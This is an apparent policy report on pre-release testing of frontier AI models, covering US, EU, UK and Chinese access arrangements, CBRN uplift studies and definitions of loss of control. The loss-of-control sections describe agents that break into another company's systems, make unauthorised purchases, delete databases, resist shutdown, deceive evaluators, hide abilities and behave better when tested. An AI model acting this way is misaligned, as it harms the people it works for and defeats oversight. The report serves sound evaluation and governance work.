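President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave these requests much more weight. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

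The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to design a "voluntary framework" within 60 days. The government's 30-day window comes before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, and not before public release, as press accounts often describe it. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone else in November, the window opens at the beginning of September.

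The framework covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency designates as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that is highly capable in biology but can't hack could fall outside it. The order requires protection for a developer's intellectual property and confidential information, but it does not mention reduced safeguards, training data or earlier test results. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

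The seven-page framework, dated 31 July 2026, may contain further terms, but the administration has kept it secret. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for it on 1 September, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, answered that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. This account comes from *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a minor site, though it links to the government's letter and index.

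Officials briefed only a handful of companies on the review, and Semafor reported industry concern that the others might not volunteer because they knew too little about it. No one has to publish the results or say who took part, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

How voluntary the framework is depends on what happens to a company that declines. In June, before the framework existed, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A formal requirement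 would be on weak legal ground. Just Security points out that the administration would need either a new law from Congress or an existing statutory power, and the order does not invoke one. A company could probably win a court challenge to such a requirement, but it might still prefer to hand over the model than to sue a government that controls its exports.

Pressure also works only on developers within reach. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and depends on cooperation that Chinese laboratories are unlikely to offer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer on two Chinese model families: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Testers can download an open model once it is public and remove its safeguards without asking anyone, but by then it is too late to get a fault fixed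 before release.

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU can demand access. Developers' own duties under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The main provisions on access are these:

- Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.
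- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when that information is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an application programming interface (API), the connection through which other software uses a model, or through other technical means, including source code.
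- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation.

These powers suit an investigation better than a pre-deployment test. The AI Office must consult the member states' AI Board before it evaluates a model, and if it is only checking compliance, it must first find the paperwork inadequate. These steps take much longer than the ten days a developer might offer AISI. The Act also attaches most of its duties to models on the European market, so the EU's legal right is strongest after release, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

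Article 92 does not mention a version of the model without safeguards. A cooperative developer would probably supply one anyway, but a hostile one could argue for months about whether "technical means" includes it. At the beginning of December 2026, the Commission's powers were four months old. The Act does not require the Commission to announce when it requests access, so the public may not hear of the first request unless it ends in a penalty.

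### Who tests first

In September 2026 the voluntary arrangements of the American and British testers came into conflict. Early that month AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model, Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The phrase "a range" would still be accurate if AISI got one strong model a year from each of two companies.

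On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover the models released that week. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic had said when announcing Mythos 5.1 that only certain US organisations could use it and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while others in London played down its effect (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

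An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that the developers were "American companies". The first reason is serious when a model is good at finding software flaws, because whoever gets it early can repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software and need the head start too. If the US uses the full 30 days the order allows and the developer releases the model to the public on the thirty-first, AISI gets no access before release. In August it was still unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

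The administration dropped its request in October. Developers may now give AISI early access without displeasing the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. The interruption is usually given as 17 days, counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, but AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer.

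Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, credited a recent summit with King Charles III with bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he answered, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed." NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was confident AISI would get the latest generation of models, but the remarks it reports did not mention Mythos 5.1.

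AISI has since published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers clearly had a useful version, with the cyber safeguards off, but the published summary doesn't give the date they received it. The results came out on 1 December, some weeks after the model's release. Publishing after release is normal, since a public account of unfixed faults would help attackers, but it means outsiders can't use publication dates to check whether early access has returned.

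### Voluntary access or legal powers

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that AISI and the American centre were testing models within about a year of being founded, without waiting for a legislature to define a frontier model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024. It endorses a proposal that developers share significantly more capable models a few weeks before release. The proposal would need no new law.

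Candour is a better argument for trust between companies and testers than speed. A company that trusts its testers may tell them about a strange result that no official would have known to ask for. Hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading labs helped AISI build trust with companies, according to a CEPA commentary, though its author is a policy fellow sponsored by Google, whose models AISI tests. In September, however, trust between AISI and the companies was not enough, because a third party stepped in. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, had told CEPA that the partnership with Washington was "very robust", which may well be true, but the partnership did not prevent the request.

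The main argument for legal powers is that they would cover developers that don't want to cooperate. The companies proudest of their safety work are likely to volunteer, but a company with something to hide can decline by citing a busy release schedule. A law would apply to both, and it would let a minister say openly that a company had refused. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to have an independent outside auditor check their controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

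The James Madison Institute's main objection is that a regulatory choke point, however well meant, will become a political tool for whoever governs next. The events of June show that this danger is real, but they happened without any such law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration acted against Anthropic without formal testing or an agreed threshold, and that it should have sought proper statutory authority. A law can also let a testing body examine a model for, say, 30 days without giving it any say over release. A hostile minister could then do little more than waste the company's time, and a court could review repeated demands.

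A legal duty to give testers access before release might make companies less candid, since their lawyers would decide what the duty covered. To avoid this, the law could set a minimum and let testers and companies agree on more access. Barring testers from imposing fines themselves would also help, though companies would still wonder what the testers passed on to the regulator.

A British law could require an American company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but if the White House told the company not to, British customers would probably get the model late or not at all. The British government has shown little willingness to enter such a dispute. Asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments, Narayan replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament.

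For a country with large developers of its own, a narrow law that gives a right of access but no veto looks better on balance than goodwill alone, though no country has tried one for long enough to know how it affects developers' candour. A country that imports its frontier models has much less to gain from such a law, and should probably put its effort into agreements with the companies and their home government.

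### Terms for an access agreement

An agreement that says only that a developer will "share models for testing" leaves every difficult question for the week of the release. A useful one would settle at least the following:

1. The developer names the exact version it is sharing, and shares the model again if later training changes it substantially.
2. The testing period has a minimum length in working days. It starts when the testers' tools run properly with the model, since a broken connection can easily use up the first three.
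3. Testers receive the public version and one with reduced safeguards, together with a written note of what the developer has removed.
4. Usage limits are high enough to run long tasks many times in parallel, and the agreement says who pays for the computing.
5. The developer discloses its own test results, including abandoned or embarrassing ones, and says whether it trained the model on similar tests or removed any subjects from its data.
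6. The agreement states who can read the testers' questions and the model's answers, how long anyone keeps them, and where classified tests take place.
7. Testers contain the model to an agreed standard. If it reaches a real system anyway, they know whom to telephone that night.
8. The developer may correct errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets before publication, but it may not hold back an unwelcome conclusion.
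9. If another government asks the developer to delay or refuse access, the developer tells the testing body promptly, unless the law forbids it.
10. Access continues after release, for checking repairs and for testing major updates.

Access can thin out without anyone ending an agreement. These signs suggest that it is happening:

- The model arrives later each time, while the release date stays where it was.
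- A developer sends its smaller models promptly and its strongest one only after release, or sends one version with the filters on because the other "isn't ready".
- The phrase "tested before release" disappears from the testing body's reports, leaving only "tested".
- Ministers who used to name the models their testers had seen start to speak of excellent relationships with industry.
- Staff learn of a new model from the developer's website.

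## Defining CBRN risk so that it can be tested

Once testers have a model, they need to know what to look for. "CBRN risk" sounds specific, but it leaves five questions open:

1. Which weapons count? Some definitions cover all four CBRN types, others only chemical and biological weapons.
2. Which step towards a weapon? Explaining the science is different from helping someone get materials, make a weapon or use it.
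3. Whose ability? A model might be useless to a specialist and a great help to a first-year student, or the reverse.
4. Compared with what? The alternative could be a library, a search engine or a model that is already on sale.
5. How much harm? An attack that injures three people and one that kills thousands are both CBRN attacks.

### Official answers

The EU's definition is the broadest. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers risks from enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing their potential impact, at any step from designing a weapon to using it. This includes help for trained specialists as well as beginners. But the code doesn't quantify "significantly" and lets developers define their own risk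 tiers, so two companies could apply it in good faith and disagree about the same model.

American states have defined harm more exactly. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), concerns models whose "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a similar AI model, so a developer can't excuse its model because a rival's gives the same answers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill had set the floor at 100 deaths or serious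 injuries, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

President Biden's 2023 executive order was more specific about who might misuse a model. A NIST tender listed on BidNet Direct quotes the order's reference to models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 selects models by their hacking ability. Federal priorities on weapons can now be seen mainly in what the American testing body buys. The contractor Signature Science announced an agreement, worth up to $3 million, to help that body test models' chemical and biological capabilities.

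The 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but not radiological ones. The inclusion of missiles is unusual. The framework sets out principles but gives no casualty figure or baseline, so a laboratory that wants to test for this risk has to choose its own.

Leading developers have their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the policies in force in November 2025, including Anthropic's of May 2025 and OpenAI's of April 2025. Anthropic's threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. OpenAI's covered only biological and chemical threats. A model met it if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could do with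 the tools available in 2021.

| Question | How the texts answer it |
|---|---|
| Which weapons? | All four CBRN types: EU, California, New York, US order of 2023, Anthropic. Biological and chemical: OpenAI. Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile: China. |
| Which step? | Design through to use: EU, US order of 2023. Obtaining and deploying: Anthropic. Creation or release: California. Creation: OpenAI. |
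| Whose ability? | Any malicious actor: EU. Non-experts: US order of 2023. People with basic technical training: Anthropic, OpenAI. Anyone, if the help is expert-level: California, New York. |
| Compared with what? | Public sources other than AI models: California. Tools of 2021: OpenAI. No baseline: EU, US order of 2023, China. |
| How much harm? | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage: California, New York. No figure: EU, US order of 2023, China. |

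A definition of CBRN risk can reasonably leave some weapons out. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can copy, covers only chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. It omits radiological weapons because they would probably kill relatively few, and nuclear weapons because getting the material is a physical obstacle that no model can remove. However, using a single death threshold for chemical and biological weapons treats them as more alike than they are. In a forum discussion of the post *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, one contributor noted that a pathogen can spread from person to person, while the amount released limits most chemical harm.

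### Uplift depends on the baseline

A definition based on uplift answers the fourth question only if it specifies the alternative used for comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word doesn't specify what quantity a study estimates.

Suppose that 30 per cent of volunteers complete a harmless practice task with a new model, 20 per cent with web search and 28 per cent with the developer's previous model. The new model's uplift is 10 percentage points over web search and 2 points over the previous model. If the definition treats 10 points as material, the new model reaches the threshold when compared with web search but falls well short when compared with the previous model, even though the success rates are the same.

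The web-search baseline measures what the model adds for someone without AI, while the previous-model baseline measures what one more release adds to the help already available. The previous-model baseline makes most sense when attackers are certain to have access to the older model, for example because its weights are public and can't be recalled. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the developer's model with a similar open model and reported no gain in the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity. The case for this baseline is weaker when the older model runs on the developer's own servers, since the company could still restrict it.

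With a moving baseline, a steady rise in risk can also go unnoticed. If each release raises beginners' success rate by 4 points, five releases take it from 20 to 40 per cent without any of them reaching a 10-point threshold. OpenAI's fixed reference year prevents this. The EU code partly guards against it. A developer can skip the full assessment for a model that is about as safe as a "safe reference model", but the reference must either predate the code or have passed the full assessment itself, so a model that skipped the assessment can't serve as the reference for its successor.

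Small trials can't reliably detect small differences between models. A trial needs about 290 people in each group to distinguish true success rates of 20 and 30 per cent, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It needs about 8,000 in each to distinguish 28 from 30 per cent. A developer that uses a hundred volunteers to compare its new model with a slightly weaker one will almost certainly report no significant uplift, even if the new model is better.

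Web search isn't a fixed baseline either, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Researchers have to block these answers to create a group without AI, and that group then resembles the public of 2021 more than the public of 2026.

It is probably best to report uplift against both baselines and to state in the definition which one decides the verdict. The web-search figure seems the better choice, because earlier releases alone can't shrink it.

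### Knowledge questions

The cheapest and quickest CBRN test is a set of questions with known answers. A common one is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice test. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. According to the report, the test doesn't assess whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

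DualChem, published in October 2026, is the first such test from a partnership between CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts wrote 600 questions on topics that have both harmless and harmful uses, such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed the questions. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored roughly 67 per cent. The questions are not public, which keeps developers from training on them.

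The models also rated the danger of questions quite differently from the experts, and when they recognised a question as dual-use they mostly answered it anyway. Their willingness to answer didn't depend on the balance of risk and benefit, which is more worrying than how often they answered, since answering a chemist's ordinary question is usually right.

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Questions put to models aren't enough to measure this, because uplift also depends on how well the novice would do without a model. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. A model that scores 50 per cent does better than working chemists if they score 40, but much worse if they score 95.

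Models seem to classify danger more accurately when given explicit criteria. In *SciHazard* (2026), a committee of three models used written rules to sort scientific questions into five severity levels. It matched the experts' labels 91 per cent of the time, and every disagreement was by a single level. The task differs from DualChem's, so the scores aren't comparable, but the result suggests that vague definitions cause trouble for automated testing as well as for officials.

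Testers can bring questions closer to the real risk by making them more specific. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes testing a Meta model with public tests and two private sets, one on dual-use skills and one on work that applies directly to harmful biological agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. Even then, a high score is a reason to test further, because, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has warned, people easily overinterpret success on a specific task as proof of a more general ability. A low score is more useful, provided that the model answered as well as it could. If testers mark refusals as wrong answers, a model that could answer correctly but often refuses will also score low.

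### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model and judge its answers. Only someone who knows the subject can recognise a subtle error that would make a procedure fail, or a small hint that would save a beginner months. The method finds problems that a fixed list of questions would miss.

A specialist who gets dangerous information from a model has shown that the model can provide it, but not how often it would, or whether a beginner would have known what to ask. If the specialist finds nothing, they may have run out of time. Without a comparison group, testers can't tell how much of the model's help was available elsewhere.

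Red-teamers can add a comparison group that works without the model. In a RAND study, 15 teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some using only the internet and others using the internet and a model. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were. However, the models dated from the summer of 2023, and the study had too few teams to detect anything but a very large effect.

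### Controlled studies with people

A controlled uplift study gives the same task to people with the model and people without it, and compares the results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) answered all five questions before they began the study reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The study, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covered all four weapon types, several steps, from obtaining materials to carrying out an attack, and scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. For three of the weapon types, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field. Participants without the model had ordinary web search instead.

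The 527 participants wrote plans that nobody carried out. One group worked with web search only, another with a pre-release model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved the model. Uplift counted as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

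Only radiological weapons met that standard. After retraining the model and updating its filters, the developer retested it and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. OpenAI's threshold, METR's template and China's list all leave out radiological weapons. METR's reason, low expected deaths, may still be sound, since the Amazon scenarios counted casualties rather than deaths. But a testing body that had adopted any of those three lists would not have tested for radiological risk.

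The study also asked experts whether the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. They judged that it did for 69 per cent of the chemical plans, 68 per cent of the radiological, 26 per cent of the nuclear and 19 per cent of the biological, all above the study's threshold of 10 per cent. A government that asks about "expert-level assistance", as California does, could therefore be alarmed by the same data that would reassure a government that asks about uplift, at least for three of the four weapon types. The threshold came from discussions with experts, and a high enough one would have changed the result.

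Two other studies focused on biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts who had worked without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

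Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, attempting harmless tasks that model parts of a virus-research workflow. Four of the 77 people with AI models and the internet finished the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). But the AI group got further on almost every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

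### Whether such studies overstate or understate the danger

The gap between the two biology studies is the best evidence that computer-based tests overstate the danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. Much laboratory skill is manual and visual, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Written plans have a similar weakness, because experts can only estimate whether they would work. The laboratory trial was easier than real life in one respect, because it gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, which someone acting alone would have to build.

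The laboratory trial, however, was too small for the observed success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the observed rates, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, although the upper end of their estimated range makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users.

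Novices also fail to get all the help that models can give. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than novices using the same kinds of models. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. The review suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can spot wrong answers. Tests of novices could therefore miss the group that benefits most, which is a reason to include more than one skill level in the definition.

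Averages also hide the rare successes that worry a testing body, and a group with bad intentions would choose its most able member rather than a random volunteer. Trials that give a chatbot to a beginner also don't measure the risk from agents. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) locates the distinctive danger in systems that combine knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical work.

For the models of mid-2025, the evidence favours the sceptics. Quiz scores and desk exercises made those models look more useful to a beginner in a laboratory than they were. The finding doesn't carry over to the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and a testing body that quoted their upper limit for a model released this autumn would be relying on evidence from older models.

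## Defining loss of control so that it can be tested

Testers who study CBRN risk can measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. This method doesn't work for loss of control, because the model itself causes the damage rather than a human attacker. The worst form of loss of control, in which people can never bring a system back under control, has not happened, so nobody can check a test for it against a real case.

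"Loss of control" covers events that have little in common. It can mean a single violation of an instruction, such as a coding agent deleting a database that its user had told it to leave alone, or a system that people cannot stop. It can also mean a slow handover of decisions, in which officials approve a system's proposals without reading them until they no longer know how to do the work themselves. The deletion would appear in a log within minutes, but the handover might take ten years, with no single logged event to show when it happened.

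In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked to other industries for help with a definition and found little. A car out of control has skidded off its driver's intended path, and in the nuclear industry the phrase can refer to a runaway reaction or a missing radioactive source, but neither cars nor reactors make plans. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, found no established definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese writing, so it used the ordinary word, which has two senses. A thing can stop working as people want, or people can lose the ability to manage it. If an agent disobeys and its user switches it off a minute later, control has been lost only in the first sense.

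Some legal definitions of loss of control are very broad. The definition in a 2025 US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that answers in French after its operator asked for English.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to clarify what loss of control means by collecting scenarios instead of definitions. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

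They then placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. From this they derived three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. In one example, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking, although its user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
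- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The main example is human extinction.

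The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage. The researchers reached this figure by adjusting for inflation a threshold from a 2011 American assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost $1 billion or more. They found no figure for the upper threshold and drew it only as an illustration.

Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded loss of control and four were strict, and the least costly had an estimated cost of $30 billion. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations, which include everything that had happened by 2025, should not count as loss of control. The sample only weakly supports this, because people who write scenarios mostly write about disasters, and including only scenarios whose cost could be estimated probably skewed the sample further towards large ones.

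Persistence is also less independent than it appears, because the researchers couldn't estimate it separately and used the same cost figure for both axes. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers faster than anyone can delete the copies, but its only effect is modest bills. It would count as a deviation by cost, even though the written definition excludes models that can't easily be contained. A testing body would want to know about this model long before the bills reached $1.4 billion.

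The taxonomy is therefore more useful for planning emergency responses than for grading a test. Apart from accidents, everything a tester sees before release will be a deviation, so testers need to work out which deviations are early warnings. How hard they found it to stop the model is probably a better clue than how much damage the episode caused.

### The European and international definitions

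The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read strictly, this wording could cover a single failure to direct a model, and so could apply to products already on sale. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this, because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. This is a good legal argument, but testers still have no dividing line between an ordinary failure and a systemic one.

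The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, sets a much higher bar. Its 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition describes full loss of control as a state in which people would find it extremely difficult or even impossible to regain effective control, according to *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. In February 2026 the report's experts judged that existing systems lacked the full set of abilities needed for this.

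Definitions of loss of control differ widely, as responses to an accident in July 2026 show. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The first brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI discussed the accident under the heading of the risk of losing human control, according to CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao, applying the International AI Safety Report's definition, argued that one intrusion is very far from a system that people can never control again. Both can be right, because the UN panel named a risk and the newspaper described an outcome.

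### How China's framework divides the risk

China's main text on the subject is a framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is not binding, but regulators can judge companies against it, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

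Earlier versions treated loss of control mostly as a future scenario. In 2024 TC260 would not rule out that AI might one day gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. It also added a principle of preventing loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the 2025 version.

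TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also covers behaviour that developers and testers have already reported. The committee sorts risks by where they arise. Inherent risks come from defects in the technology, application risks from its use, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society. Behaviour related to loss of control appears in all three classes, so a tester who turned the framework into a checklist would get at least these entries:

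1. Under model defects, "behaviour deviates from expectation". The model takes permissions or resources without authorisation, gets round safeguards, deceives evaluators, hides its abilities or refuses instructions. Testers can look for all of this in the model itself, inside a closed environment.
2. Under application risks, faults in an agent's planning and permissions. The agent misunderstands what the user wants, drifts from its task or uses tools it has no right to use. Here the testers need the finished agent with its real tools.
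3. Also under application risks, robots and vehicles that work in groups. One unit goes out of control and the failure spreads to the others. This calls for a test of the whole fleet, or a good simulation of it.
4. Also under application risks, autonomous cyberattack. An agent with a legitimate task decides by itself to attack another system. Testers would give an agent a harmless task and put a vulnerable system within reach.
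5. Under derivative risks, escape from human control. TC260 introduces it alongside AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics. No single test can show it.

Most of these entries are far easier to test than the EU's one-sentence definition. People can dispute what "reliably direct" means, but testers can check a log to see whether a model disabled a shutdown script, one of TC260's examples.

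The division also creates problems because the classes overlap. The July break-in belongs under both model defects and autonomous cyberattack. Two teams might each report it, so that one event looks like two, or each might leave it to the other. Because the framework's countermeasures follow the same three classes, the teams could also recommend different repairs.

A bigger problem is that the behaviours in the framework's entries are most dangerous in combination. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 3 per cent of runs, sometimes takes permissions it wasn't given, and can break into a weakly defended server. A team responsible for any one of these findings might reasonably rate it as moderate, but a model that does all three could leave its test environment and resist removal. Testers using the framework should therefore add an entry for runs in which the same model has the chance to do all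 three.

Chinese policy also uses "loss of control" for much smaller failures. Rules issued in May 2026 by the cyberspace regulator and two other government bodies list "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The rules require developers to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour. A failure that a company can recover from would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, so Chinese and British reports of "loss of control" could describe events of very different severity.

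### What institutions measure instead

Nobody can test for the worst case directly, so institutions measure abilities and behaviour that a system would probably need to cause it. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities are necessary, which smaller skills make them up, or how much of each is too much. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists loss-of-control risk assessment as needing research. Any loss-of-control threshold in a developer's policy is therefore a judgement, and is less well supported than the casualty figures in California's CBRN definition.

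Autonomy on long tasks is the easiest ability to score. METR, for instance, estimates the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes about half the time. The measure is relevant because a system that can't stay on task for more than ten minutes could hardly evade its operators for a week. But an obedient model and a disobedient one can get the same score, because it doesn't measure what a model does to other people's systems while working. The tasks also rarely include an opponent, whereas engineers would be trying to stop a system that had escaped.

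The ability to do AI research is a more indirect measure. A model that can improve AI might speed up development until people can no longer check the results, and TC260's preface warns of such self-acceleration. Google DeepMind uses this ability as a capability threshold (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The score leaves out how the developer uses the model. A company that automatically accepts the changes a model proposes runs a much greater risk than one whose engineers read every change proposed by the same model. The measure also misses systems that could never train a model but could do great damage while running a power grid.

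In a deception test, evaluators put a model in a situation where lying would help it, then compare what it reports with what it did. A clean result is harder to interpret than a bad one, because some models recognise tests and may behave better in them. Many kinds of failure also don't require deception, since an agent can delete a database openly. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which involve no wrong goal and which they think might still occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered agents that are potentially misaligned and can become difficult to control, so an equally serious malfunction could fall outside it.

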